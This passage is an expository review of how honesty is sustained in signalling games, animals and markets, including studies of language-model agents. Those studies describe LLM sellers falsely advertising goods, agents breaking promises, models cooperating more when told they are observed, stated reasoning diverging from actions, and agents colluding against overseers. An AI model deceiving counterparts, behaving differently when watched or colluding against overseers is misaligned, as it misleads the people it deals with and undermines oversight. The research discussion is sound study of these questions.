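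Neither side can then gain by changing its behaviour. A healthy child that bluffs has a 50% chance of gaining 0.2, which exactly offsets the signal's cost of 0.1. Only 20% of signals come from needy children, and at that rate the parent does equally well by feeding a child that signals or refusing it. Even so, a signal doubles the parent's estimate of the probability that the child is needy, from 10% to 20%.

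To compare how often each equilibrium evolves, Kane and Zollman drew 1,000 random versions of the game in which full honesty was stable and ran replicator dynamics from 1,000 random starting populations in each. In almost half of the games, hardly any starting population led to full honesty. The hybrid equilibrium evolved considerably more often in games with lower-cost signals, and it also evolved more often than full honesty when both a low-cost and a high-cost signal were available. Because the parameters were drawn at random and not from real animals, these results show which equilibrium is easier to reach in the model, not how common each is in nature.

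An experiment with people supports the idea that partial honesty can last. In *Communication without common interest*, Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2020) set the cost of signalling too low to align the players' interests, and some communication still took place. Tests on animals are harder to interpret. Blue-footed boobies, a seabird, sometimes ignore a begging chick for 20 minutes before feeding it. The biologist Hugh Drummond told Scientific American that this may be the inconsistent response the theory predicts, or the parents may be waiting for the food to digest.

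### Punishing liars

Receivers can also punish liars directly. Male sparrows with larger black bibs tend to be better fighters. A bib takes almost no resources to grow, but other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their strength. Lachmann and colleagues attribute the difference between sparrows and peacocks to a sparrow's ability to test a rival's strength by starting a fight. They predict that signals that take few resources to produce will be honest when sender and receiver want the same thing, or when the receiver can verify the claim.

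Punishment has some advantages over costs that are part of the signal. Peacocks that evolved a way to grow a long train with less energy would benefit, and enough such changes could make the train useless as evidence. A liar has no such control over how severely others punish it. Punishment can also depend on the meaning of a whole sentence, whereas it is hard to make false sentences more costly to produce than true ones.

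People also tend to punish only the falsehoods that hurt them. In an example from Lachmann and colleagues, a dealer sells a car that gets 20 miles per gallon. A buyer who was promised 30 may sue, but a buyer who expected 10 has no reason to complain. This fits a definition of lying that depends on the sender's gain. But the penalty depends on what the receiver believes happened, so a receiver's mistake can get an honest sender punished. If sparrows often misread one another's bibs, honest birds also end up in harmful fights.

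Punishment also needs someone willing to carry it out. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* (Clark and Kimbrough, 2017) avoids this problem by making punishment profitable. The idea comes from paper wasps, whose facial markings indicate how aggressive they are. The model has 3,000 agents in three castes of different strength, and each agent can signal its own caste or another. A weak agent can pose as strong to frighten rivals away, and a strong one can pose as weak to lure them into a fight.

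The agent from the stronger caste wins any fight and takes 25%, 50% or 75% of the loser's resources, depending on the winner's caste. This share rises by 25 percentage points if the loser had lied. When an agent runs low on resources, a new one replaces it and copies the signalling strategy of the richer of two randomly chosen members of its caste. At the start, 85% of agents lied.

After two million encounters, this severe punishment had eliminated lying in the middle caste and almost eliminated it in the other two. When Clark and Kimbrough halved the settings, the middle caste still became entirely honest, but about a third of the strongest agents kept lying. The liars in that caste held three to four times as many resources as its honest members, probably because an agent is penalized only when it loses, and strong agents seldom lose. At a tenth of the original settings, the strongest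 caste didn't become any more honest.

The results for light punishment are weaker evidence than they appear. Clark and Kimbrough scaled down the penalty for lying together with the agents' starting resources, their upkeep and what a winner ordinarily took. Under the lightest settings, an average of one member of the strongest caste died per run, compared with more than 10,000 under the severe settings. Strategies changed only when an agent died, so selection had barely begun to act on that caste. The halved settings are better evidence that moderate punishment leaves some deception in place.

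### Staked warrants

A staked warrant is an engineered version of the same deterrent. The seller attaches a deposit to a claim, and a buyer who finds the claim false can pay a small fee to challenge it. If the challenge succeeds, the seller forfeits the deposit to the buyer. Otherwise the seller gets it back, so a truthful warrant costs almost nothing. Platforms can also base penalties on complaints, and agents can write penalties into contracts with one another. A warrant differs from these because it covers a single claim and the seller chooses whether to offer it.

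For the seller in the earlier example, who gained g = 3 from each believed lie, a deposit E changes the condition for honesty to

g ≤ q · (E + δ · 2/(1 − δ)).

With δ = 0.5, future trade was worth only 2, and no detection probability could make honesty worthwhile. A deposit of 4 makes it worthwhile once the detection probability q reaches 1/2. With a large enough deposit, honesty can be worthwhile even in a final round, when there is no future trade to lose.

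Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested warrants in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market whose buyers and sellers are language-model agents. A seller's profit on each item is

profit = P − C − F · E,

where P is the price for the advertised quality, C is the cost of making the item and E is the deposit. F is 1 if a buyer successfully challenges the claim and 0 otherwise. A high-quality item costs $4 to make and sells for $8, and a low-quality item costs $2 and sells for $3. The deposit on a claim of high quality is $8.

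Suppose a seller makes a low-quality item and advertises it as high-quality. Without a warrant, the seller earns 8 − 2 = $6, compared with $4 for an honest high-quality sale. With a warrant, a successful challenge reduces this to 8 − 2 − 8 = −$2. If buyers successfully challenge a share q of these warranted sales, the seller's expected profit is 6 − 8q, which is below $4 when q is above 1/4. A challenge has a $1 fee and an $8 reward, so a buyer gains on average by challenging whenever the chance of fraud is above 1/8.

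The threshold of 1/4 comes from comparing one false listing with one honest one. But sellers have $18 to spend each round, enough to make four high-quality items or nine low-quality ones. If deposits don't come out of this budget, nine false listings with warrants earn 54 − 72q dollars, while four honest ones earn $16. Lying is then more profitable until buyers catch about 53% of the false listings.

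### Warrants in a market of language models

Lei and colleagues ran markets with ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. Every agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model much less capable than the best current ones. In some markets buyers could only rate sellers, while in others sellers could also offer warrants. The table shows averages per run, with five runs of each condition.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
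|---|---|---|
| Low-quality items sold as high-quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All items sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Total seller profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Total buyer benefit | $776 | $1,485 |

The share of sales that were false fell from about 13% to 3%, and buyers and sellers both earned more. The gains came mainly from sellers making more high-quality goods, each of which creates $8 of combined value, compared with $2 for an honest low-quality sale.

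The comparison gives ratings less chance to deter lying than a real market would. Buyers had so much money that they bought every item offered, so sellers never lost a sale because of a bad rating. According to Lei and colleagues' analysis, a seller who cared only about profit would have lied about every item in the ratings-only market. The sellers were far more honest than that, possibly because they thought ratings mattered. They had been told that buyers had limited budgets and might not buy everything.

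The totals also suggest that sellers almost never lost a deposit. An honest sale adds the same amount to seller profit as to buyer benefit. An unpunished false sale adds $6 to seller profit and takes $4 from buyer benefit, which widens the gap between them by $10. With warrants, the gap was $140, exactly what 14 unpunished false sales would produce. Any forfeited deposits would have narrowed it. The warrants therefore seem to have worked by changing what sellers offered, while the remaining liars avoided the penalty. A liar can avoid it by leaving the warrant off, which makes sense if buyers will buy the item anyway.

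In a further test, Lei and colleagues fed sellers messages about financial trouble. With ratings alone, false sales averaged between 7.4 and 9.8 per run. With warrants, the average fell to zero when the messages concerned higher platform fees and to 1.0 when they concerned debt. Warrants made little difference when the messages described a price war, with 8.0 false sales compared with 9.8 under ratings alone. Buyers and sellers earned more with warrants in all three cases.

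Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants are weakest when competition squeezes profit margins. But the platform fixed all prices, so talk of a price war didn't change what a lie could earn. The counts also varied widely between runs. False sales under ratings alone were much lower in these markets than the 45.8 in the original ones, which had no channel for messages, so the test can't separate the effect of financial stress from the effect of letting sellers communicate.

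Lei and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Mehta and colleagues (2025) in which language models sold to human buyers. The sellers advertised deceptively when only their reputation was at stake. Warrants reduced the deception and raised honest sellers' profits, so their effect is less likely to depend on the buyers being language models.

Warrants work best when buyers refuse to trust claims that lack them. If buyers in TruthMarketTwin rejected every claim of high quality made without a warrant, a liar would have to risk the deposit or make no sale. Honest sellers would offer warrants because they expected to get their deposits back, and warrants would then separate true claims from false ones.

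Buyers must also be able to check a claim after the purchase, and somebody has to judge disputes accurately. TruthMarketTwin reveals an item's true quality to its buyer and never rules against an honest seller. If honest sellers lost their deposits in a share f of sales, an honest high-quality item would earn only 4 − 8f. Lying on a single item would then be deterred only if q exceeded f by more than 1/4. A judge who upheld half of the challenges to false claims but wrongly penalised 30% of honest sales would leave lying profitable.

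Finally, challenging a claim must cost much less than the deposit. A $1 fee is reasonable for an $8 deposit, but testing a cheap product or auditing a piece of advice may cost more than any deposit a seller would put up. The deposit also has to stay locked up for years if the truth of a claim takes that long to emerge, as with the quality of a peacock's genes.

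## Repeated dealings with the same partner

The risk of losing a regular customer deters a seller from lying just as the risk of losing a deposit does, but nobody has to put up money. In the seller example, future trade at δ = 0.9 is worth 18, so the risk of losing it deters a lie as well as a deposit of 18 would in a one-off sale.

A temporary boycott can be enough to deter lying. Suppose the buyer discovers every lie and stays away for a few rounds before coming back. At δ = 0.9, missing one sale costs the seller 1.8, which is less than the 3 gained by lying, but missing two costs 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42, so a two-round boycott is enough. A short boycott also does less harm to an honest seller whom the buyer has wrongly suspected. At δ = 0.6, a temporary boycott is too weak, because even a permanent one costs the seller only 3, the same as the gain from lying.

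### Axelrod's tournaments

The best-known evidence on repeated dealings comes from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod described in 1980. They tested cooperation rather than honesty, since the programs played the prisoner's dilemma and could not send messages. Fourteen people entered programs in the first tournament, and Axelrod added one that moved at random. Each program played every other program and a copy of itself for 200 rounds, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. Two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

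Tit-for-tat, the simplest program entered, won with an average of 504 points per match. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. The top eight programs never defected first, and they averaged between 472 and 504 points. The best of the others averaged 401. Axelrod published these results and invited new entries. Tit-for-tat won again in a field of 62, although the entrants knew it was the program to beat.

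Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner within a match, because it defects only after the partner has. It won by establishing cooperation with many partners, while more aggressive programs got stuck in mutual defection with one another. Its success also depended on which other programs entered. Axelrod calculated that a more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. John Maynard Smith submitted it to the second, where some new programs exploited its leniency, and it finished 24th.

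No move in these tournaments was made by mistake. If players occasionally make the wrong move, one error can set two tit-for-tat players retaliating in turn until another error changes the pattern. Over a long match, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four combinations of moves, so they average 2.25 points per round instead of 3, the same as if both had tossed coins. This is true however rare the errors are.

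Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied two strategies that cope better. Generous tit-for-tat, from 1992, forgives a defection with probability x. Defecting once against it gains 2 immediately but loses 3 in the next round if the partner retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − x. Defection therefore brings no net gain as long as x is at most 1/3. With x = 1/3 and 1% of moves going wrong, two generous players average about 2.97.

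Win-stay lose-shift, a strategy from 1993, repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 and switches after earning 0 or 1. If two players use it and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. The strategy also exploits partners that never retaliate. Its weakness is that it cooperates every other round with a partner that always defects, so that partner averages 3 per round, as much as it would have earned from steady mutual cooperation.

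In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered extortion strategies, which use retaliation for profit. An extortioner can choose its responses so that, whatever the partner does, it earns three times as much above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 as the partner does. The partner then does best by always cooperating, which earns it 1.91 per round while the extortioner earns 3.73. An agent that learns to raise its reward can therefore give in to an unfair partner. But two extortioners earn only 1 each when they meet, so extortion does badly once it becomes common.

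These results also apply to broken promises. An agent that promises to cooperate and then defects has lied about its intention, and its partner sees the defection, so the threat of retaliation deters both the lie and the defection. But tit-for-tat punishes an agent that announces its defection as severely as one that promised to cooperate, so the tournaments reward cooperation, not truthfulness. They also assume that each agent sees everything its partner does, which fails when, for example, a buyer never learns that a claim was false and so has no reason to retaliate.

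### A known last round

Repeated dealings encourage honesty less if both sides know when they will end. Suppose a seller and a buyer know they will trade exactly ten times, and the buyer leaves after any exposed lie. If the buyer trusts the seller to the end, the seller's best plan is to make nine honest sales and lie in the tenth, when there is no further trade to lose.

A buyer who foresees this won't believe the tenth claim. The seller then has no later trade to protect in the ninth round and will lie, so the buyer shouldn't believe that claim either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma of any known length, it leads to defection in every round.

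The entrants in Axelrod's first tournament knew the number of rounds. For the second, Axelrod gave each match about a 0.35% chance of ending after every move, or a δ of about 0.9965. No round was certain to be the last, so entrants could not reason backward from a known final round.

The full argument assumes that both agents know which round is last, know that the other knows it, and reason backward from it. Agents that learn by trial and error don't reason this way. A learning seller would probably discover first that lying benefits it in the final round. Once buyers had learned to disbelieve final-round claims, lying would start to benefit the seller one round earlier. Honesty could therefore erode gradually from the last round backward, and a population might look honest for a long time before that happened.

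### Lies that come to light

Silk, Kaldor and Boyd applied the logic of repeated dealings to animal signals in 2000. They showed that signals that take little effort to make can stay honest between animals with conflicting interests if the same individuals meet repeatedly. Their example was the rhesus macaque, a monkey whose females call softly as they approach one another. A high-ranking female usually approaches peacefully, perhaps to handle an infant, but she sometimes attacks. The other female wants to stay if the approach is peaceful and flee if it is an attack. An attacker could therefore gain by giving the peaceful call, but her victim would discover the lie at once and stop believing her.

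A simple version of the condition resembles the seller's. Suppose a false call gains the attacker h, a share p of her approaches are peaceful, and being believed is worth v to her on each of those. Honesty pays if

h ≤ p · v · δ/(1 − δ).

With p = 0.8, v = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right side is 7.2, so a false call would have to be worth more than seven peaceful visits. At δ = 0.5, the right side is 0.8. Females that often want to attack also have less reason to be honest, because their smaller p means they lose less when others stop believing them.

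Observations of baboons fit this account. In *Strategic Use of Affiliative Vocalizations by Wild Female Baboons*, Silk, Seyfarth and Cheney (2016) analysed 12,263 approaches among 64 females in Botswana. The approaching female grunted in 28% of them. The odds that she would then be aggressive were about an eighth as high after a grunt as after a silent approach, and the odds of friendly contact, such as grooming, were four times as high. Females were about half as likely to grunt to their mothers and daughters, who had little reason to doubt them. *To grunt or not to grunt* (Silk, Roberts and colleagues, 2018), a similar study of olive baboons in Kenya, found that a grunt reduced by 74% the odds that the caller would attack or intimidate the other female.

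These studies show that the grunts are mostly truthful, but not what keeps them truthful. The model predicts that a female who grunts and then attacks will lose credibility with her victim, but neither study measured whether she does. The grunts might also be honest because females rarely have anything to gain from a surprise attack.

Even when every lie is exposed, repetition doesn't always produce full honesty. *Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei, 2023) models a patient sender who advises a series of receivers. Each receiver acts once but can see all the past advice and whether it was right. Suppose a broker earns 1 whenever a client buys, and that 30% of investments are good. A client buys only if the investment is at least as likely to be good as bad. The broker's discomfort from lying is c, which is less than 1.

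A completely honest broker makes a sale 30% of the time and earns 0.3 per client. The broker would prefer to recommend every good investment and 3/7 of the bad ones. Half of the recommendations would then be right, which is just enough for clients to follow them. Sales would double to 60%, and the broker would earn 0.6 − 0.3c.

If clients know c, a broker can't earn more than 0.3, however patient it is. But if c is private, brokers can benefit when clients mistake them for more scrupulous ones. Pei proves that when the possible values of c extend close to 1, there are equilibria in which every type of broker earns nearly as much as it would from the partly dishonest policy. Clients see the lies afterwards, but the advice is still worth following. Pei regards the result as a proof of concept because it covers a special class of games.

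### Lies that never come to light

A parent bird may never find out whether a chick that begged was hungry, so it can't punish individual lies, but it can notice how often the chick begs. In Rich and Zollman's model, the parent feeds a begging chick only if the chick's overall rate of begging is no higher than some limit. If the parent sets that limit to match how often the chick is actually hungry, the chick's best strategy is to beg only when it is hungry.

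The earlier Sir Philip Sidney example shows why. Begging now lowers a chick's payoff by 0.1, which is too little to keep a healthy chick honest in a single meeting, and the chick is needy in 25% of rounds. A chick that begs successfully gets 1.3, whether it is needy or healthy. That is 0.6 more than a needy chick gets by staying silent, but only 0.1 more than a healthy one gets.

Suppose the parent tolerates begging in 25% of rounds, which limits how many useful claims the chick can make. The chick is needy in exactly 25% of rounds, so its real needs use up the whole quota. Each claim it makes when healthy therefore replaces one it could have made when needy, gaining it 0.1 and losing it 0.6. Lying leaves the chick worse off even though the parent never learns that any particular claim was false.

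An honest chick averages 1.225 per round. A chick that begged every round would average 1.3 until its parent noticed, a gain of 0.075. If the parent then stopped responding, the chick would fall silent and average 1.075, or 0.15 less than an honest chick. If future rounds count as much as present ones, an overclaiming chick does worse than an honest one once the parent has ignored it for more than half as long as it took to notice.

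The parent's threat to ignore the chick is less convincing with these numbers. Feeding a needy chick benefits the parent by 0.2, and feeding a healthy one costs it 0.05. If the chick begs every round, the parent still gains an average of 0.0125 per round by always feeding it. Rich and Zollman show that the honest outcome is a Nash equilibrium, but they take the threat as given. A chick that tested the threat might find that the parent kept feeding it. Carrying out the threat would be in the parent's immediate interest only if the chick were needy less than 20% of the time.

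The parent does best with a limit of 25%, the true frequency of need in the model. If it tolerated begging in 40% of rounds, the chick would beg whenever it was needy and in a fifth of its healthy rounds. With a limit of 20%, the chick would have to stay silent in a fifth of the rounds when it was needy. Both of these outcomes are also equilibria. To set the right limit, the parent needs to know how often the chick is needy, and it can't learn this from the begging alone, because the chick begs as often as the limit allows. If a food shortage raised need to 40% and the parent kept the old limit, it would treat honest chicks as liars.

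Chance causes further mistakes. A chick that is needy 25% of the time will be needy in five rounds out of 20 on average, but in more than five about 38% of the time. A parent that cut off every chick claiming need more than five times would often punish honest ones. Raising the limit to eight reduces that risk to about 4% but lets a dishonest chick make three extra claims on average. The parent can be stricter with a longer record. Over 200 rounds, a limit of 60, or 30%, wrongly cuts off about the same share of honest chicks.

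Evidence from animals is mixed. Rich and Zollman cite experiments in which some rodents and primates adjusted their response to alarm calls based on how often the caller had called. But they also cite a study in which common cuckoo chicks got more food from their reed warbler hosts by begging more often than the hosts' own chicks do. Most experiments on begging have used rates found in nature, so they don't test how parents respond to a chick that begs far too much.

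### Linking decisions with a budget of claims

Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein used a similar idea in a 2007 paper on designing rules for group decisions. If people face many similar decisions, a designer can link them and require each person's reports to match the known frequencies. In the begging example, a chick that will face 20 rounds would have to report need in exactly five of them. It could choose which five, but any false claim of need would force it to deny a real need in another round.

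Some reports must still be false, because a chick won't always be needy exactly five times. On average, about 1.5 of the 20 reports (nearly 8%) would have to be false. Over 200 rounds, the share falls to about 2.4%. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that, as the number of linked decisions grows, people's reports become almost entirely truthful and the outcomes approach those a fully informed designer would choose.

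A budget avoids two weaknesses of the parent's limit. The designer commits to the rule in advance, so the rule doesn't depend on a threat that the receiver would rather not carry out. A sender that has a run of real needs keeps its credibility in later periods, although some of those needs go unmet. But the designer still has to know the true frequencies. The decisions must also be similar and independent of one another, or a sender could face several urgent needs after using up its claims on minor ones.

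### Promises between language models

Broken promises are easy to detect, so experiments on them can show whether repeated dealings make language-model agents more honest when lies are visible. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues had groups of five agents play the same game for ten rounds, and repeated each condition 20 times. In each round, the agents planned privately, made public announcements, and then acted. Afterward they saw what everyone had announced, done and earned, and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. These ratings, with short notes, were added to their instructions for the next private plan. The instructions didn't give the number of rounds, so the agents didn't know which round would be the last.

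The study covered three models and six games. In groups made up of a single model, the share of broken promises ranged from 0% to 98.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in a game about a joint project, where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. An agent gains nothing in that game by misleading the others about its effort, and Claude kept its promises from the first round, so repetition can't explain the result. Llama-4-Maverick broke 98.6% of its promises in a game about a bar that is enjoyable only when fewer than half the group go, but only 10% in a game about sharing a fishing lake.

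Two other games show how differently promise-keeping can develop. In the Diner's Dilemma, the group splits the bill. In a public-goods game, each agent has five tokens and can keep them or put them in a pool, which grows by half and is shared equally.

| Model and game | Promises broken in rounds 1, 2 and 10 | Average payoff in rounds 1 and 10 | Payoff if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Diner's Dilemma | 100%, 6%, 21% | 2.00, 2.00 | 3.00 |
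| GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 90%, 97%, 92% | 2.00, 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Claude, public goods | 100%, 17%, 8% | 5.00, 6.07 | 7.50 |
| GPT-5.2, public goods | 97%, 62%, 5% | 5.12, 5.03 | 7.50 |

In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents made far fewer false promises after the first round. They went on ordering the expensive dish but mostly stopped promising to order the cheap one. In the public-goods game, Claude became more honest and more cooperative, while GPT-5.2 became just as honest but contributed almost nothing. Honesty and cooperation therefore respond differently to repetition, even in the same game.

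Repeated dealings deter lying only when the liar benefits from the relationship. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents never stopped making false promises. They gave one another an average trust rating of 1.17 out of 5, so the promises can't have fooled many of them, and they all ordered the expensive dish anyway. Lying brought them no benefit, but there was also no cooperation for it to destroy.

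Shi and colleagues also tested groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2 agents, in which the agents ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00 each. According to the paper, both models had stopped making false promises by the fourth round, which would limit average promise-breaking over the whole game to 30%. That is plausible for groups with one GPT-5.2 agent among four Claude agents, where the averages were between 10% and 28%. It can't be right for groups with one Claude agent among four GPT-5.2 agents, where they were between 44% and 76%.

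A single Llama agent earned less than its companions. When it announced first, it earned 0.82 per round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which earned 2.62 each. These averages are consistent with the majority always ordering the expensive dish and Llama ordering the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. The gap lasted for all ten rounds and was wider when Llama announced last, after hearing everyone else's promises.

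Shi and colleagues think that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as non-binding. Some of their own data count against this. Llama's average trust in its GPT-5.2 companions stayed below 2, on a scale where 1 means that an agent will definitely defect or lie, yet it still sometimes ordered the cheap dish. In all-Llama groups, agents ordered the cheap dish even though the others had announced the expensive one. A simpler explanation is that Llama tends to order the cheap dish whatever the others promise. The disadvantage also depended on the group's make-up. Two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents earned 4.38 each, which was 2.85 more than the GPT-5.2 majority.

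## Whether lies can be seen

Regular customers can punish only the lies they learn about. In the seller example, q was the probability that a lie is detected, but a single number doesn't specify what an observer must see to detect one.

### What an environment can reveal

A buyer deciding whether to trust a seller might see the seller's acts, such as whether a parcel went out on the promised day, or learn the fact behind a claim, such as whether a ring sold as silver is silver. The buyer might also be able to inspect the seller's reasoning or program code, or learn the seller's private valuation, which is the lowest price the seller would accept.

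An observer can detect a broken promise by seeing what the agent did, and a false description by checking the thing described. A buyer whose ring arrives on time knows that the seller kept the delivery promise, but still doesn't know what the ring is made of. Access to an agent's reasoning or code can reveal what it intended, which helps to distinguish a lie from a change of mind. Access to its valuation shows how much it could gain from a deal, but exposes a lie only if the agent lied about the valuation.

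Agents aren't always more truthful when their acts are visible. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) placed 20 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in a game where they drew on a shared resource and could raid their neighbours. Agents announced whom they would raid next, if anyone, and the researchers compared each announcement with what the agent then did. They found that 44% of announcements were false when agents had no explicit permission to lie, rising to 65% when they had it.

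Some agents also saw a record of how truthful each neighbour had been. The record left the overall share of false announcements almost unchanged, but it reduced cases in which an agent promised peace and then attacked. These cases made up at most about 2% of announcements. Most false announcements were empty threats or attacks on a different target from the one named. A neighbour that escapes a threatened attack has little reason to retaliate, which may be why the record had so little effect. The researchers did not compare announcements with private plans, so some agents may have changed their minds rather than lied.

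Bhandary and colleagues also tried telling agents how much of the shared resource was left. Empty threats became more common and switched targets became less common, but the overall rate of false announcements stayed between 65% and 70%. The announcements were about attacks, so knowing the size of the resource couldn't expose a false one.

### Reading code and reasoning

In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs such as DupocBot, which cooperates only if it can find a proof, within a set length limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a program that defects against DupocBot earns 1 instead of 3, even if they meet only once. Two copies of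 DupocBot cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough.

A false promise can't fool DupocBot, because DupocBot relies on its opponent's code and ignores announcements. Language models can now write programs for games where players can read each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that they produce strategies that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it. Reading code is less useful against lies about facts outside the program. A seller's program might show that it will ship a ring, but not that the ring is silver.

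Full access to another agent's code is rare, so Duclaux and colleagues also modelled partial access, such as knowing only which family of models an opponent belongs to. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased cooperation both in equilibrium and under replicator dynamics. They treat this as a danger because cooperation in their model represents collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check one another. Agents that can read each other's code can make reliable agreements, including ones against their overseers.

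Written reasoning is weaker evidence than code, because it doesn't determine what an agent does. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), language models bargained over prices and recorded explanations that their opponents couldn't see. In 180 negotiations without full information, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 tried 13 times to accept a deal that would have lost it money. In 11 of those cases, its explanation recommended rejecting the offer, so an observer who relied on it would have predicted the wrong action.

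### Honest in public, hypocritical in private

Most environments show some of an agent's acts and hide others. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015), in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, model a large population in which agents meet strangers and decide whether to help them. Helping costs the helper c and gives the recipient b. A share p of meetings are public, so what happens there always affects the helper's reputation. The rest are private, and word of them gets out only with probability q. The overall chance that others learn about a meeting is therefore

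q̄ = p + (1 − p)q.

An "honest" agent in this model helps anyone with a good reputation, whether or not others are watching, while a "hypocrite" does so only in public. The agents send no messages, so these strategies concern cooperation, but a hypocrite's public behaviour misrepresents what it does in private.

Suppose everyone is honest and one agent refuses to help in a private meeting. It saves c. With probability q, others find out and stop helping it until they see it help someone again, which takes 1/q̄ meetings on average. The refusal therefore has an expected cost of qb/q̄, and honesty is stable if

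b/c > q̄/q.

Hypocrisy is stable if b/c > q̄/p. It wins when b/c lies between the two thresholds, where a good reputation makes helping worthwhile in public but not in private.

A more public environment can make private honesty harder to sustain, because an exposed hypocrite can repair its reputation quickly when it has many chances to help in public. Suppose b is five times c and behavior in a private meeting becomes known 10% of the time. If 20% of meetings are public, honesty is stable because b/c only has to exceed 2.8. If 80% are public, the threshold for honesty rises to 8.2, so honesty is no longer stable, while the threshold for hypocrisy is only about 1.03. Honesty would then become stable again only if the chance of exposure in private rose from 10% to more than 17%.

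Even where honesty is stable, it may not take hold. With 20% of meetings public, hypocrisy is stable too, and so is a population in which nobody ever helps. The result also depends on the rule agents use to assign reputations. Of the 256 rules that Ohtsuki and colleagues considered, 48 can support hypocrisy and only nine can support honesty. All of these rules assume that everyone agrees on each agent's reputation, but observers who form private opinions often disagree.

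The same reasoning applies to a seller who is truthful to buyers who write reviews and lies to those who usually don't. If a few good reviews quickly make up for a bad one, the occasional exposed lie does the seller little harm.

Language models also respond to being told that they are watched. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) told models playing a one-round prisoner's dilemma either that future opponents would see their choice or that it was anonymous. Three small reasoning models cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often in public, and two small instruction-tuned models 3.9 points more often. In private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against opponents with the best possible reputation than against those with a slightly worse one. Because the game ended after one round, the models had no chance to learn that a reputation was valuable and were responding to the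 description of the situation.

### When cooperating produces the signal

Some bacteria can't hide whether they cooperate, because the substance they contribute to the group is also the signal that they contribute. *Lactococcus lactis*, for example, makes an antibiotic called nisin. Each cooperating cell releases a little all the time, and releases much more once it detects enough nisin from others. This way of counting neighbours is called quorum sensing. A liar would release just enough nisin to prompt its neighbours to make more, but never increase its own production.

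*Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* (Czárán, Scheuring and colleagues, 2024) simulated 90,000 cells on a grid. Each cell had three traits that mutations could switch on or off: cooperating, sending extra signals, and responding to signals. Liars appeared only when signals took very few resources to produce and fairly few to detect, and even then they remained extremely rare. Cooperators that exaggerated their contribution never became more common than mutation alone would make them.

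Czárán and colleagues attribute this to the extra resources a liar must spend to produce the basic signal, which a cooperator produces just by contributing. As with the peacocks, this burden on liars deters lying.

Liars also have little to gain in the model. A group needs a certain number of active cooperators before anyone benefits, and cooperators start work when they count that same number of signals. If all the cells in a group count the same neighbours, a false signal is unnecessary when there are enough real cooperators, and when there are too few, it can prompt them to start work that produces no benefit. Lies can work only because cells at different places on the grid count different neighbours. Liars may therefore be rare partly because the two thresholds match, which the researchers assumed throughout.

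Visible cooperation didn't eliminate free riders. In many of the simulations, cells that neither cooperated nor signalled survived alongside cooperators or took over. They benefited from others' work without the burden of sending a false signal, so a population could have almost no lies but many agents that contributed nothing.

### Punishing lies without knowing the truth

A marketplace may never learn whether its sellers' claims are true. Few buyers can test whether a fabric is organic, and the platform sees only their complaints. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty called CARP that relies on complaints alone. Each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, displayed as a rating out of five stars, and sellers with better ratings sell more. After each round, the platform reduces a seller's reputation by

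penalty = c(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ).

Here c sets the overall strength of the penalty, D is the seller's complaint rate, τ is the rate the platform tolerates, and λ determines how much harsher the penalty is for trusted sellers. Reputation also recovers a little each round.

The tolerance protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and reputation recovers a fifth of the distance to 1 each round. If the penalty equalled the complaint rate, an honest seller would lose 0.05 every round, and its reputation would settle at 0.75, or 3.75 stars. With a tolerance of τ = 0.075, a complaint rate of 5% brings no penalty.

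Trusted sellers face steeper penalties because buyers question them less, and so notice and complain about fewer of their lies. With λ = 3.6, the penalty multiplier 1 + λr rises from 1 for a seller with no reputation to 4.6 for one with a perfect reputation. This offsets an assumed 4.6-fold fall in how often misled buyers complain.

In an example with c = 1, two sellers each have five stars. One is honest, and the other misleads half of its buyers. A fifth of the misled buyers complain, as do the usual 5% of its other buyers.

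| | Honest seller | Lying seller |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint rate D | 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 |
| Complaints above τ = 0.075 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Multiplier 1 + λr | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.23 |
| Next rating | 5 stars | 3.85 stars |

Without the multiplier, the liar would keep 4.75 stars. Even with it, the penalty for a trusted liar is fairly small. If a seller with half the reputation also misled half of its buyers, about a third of them would complain, and the penalty would be 0.32. The trusted seller receives fewer complaints, so the tolerance cancels a larger share of them.

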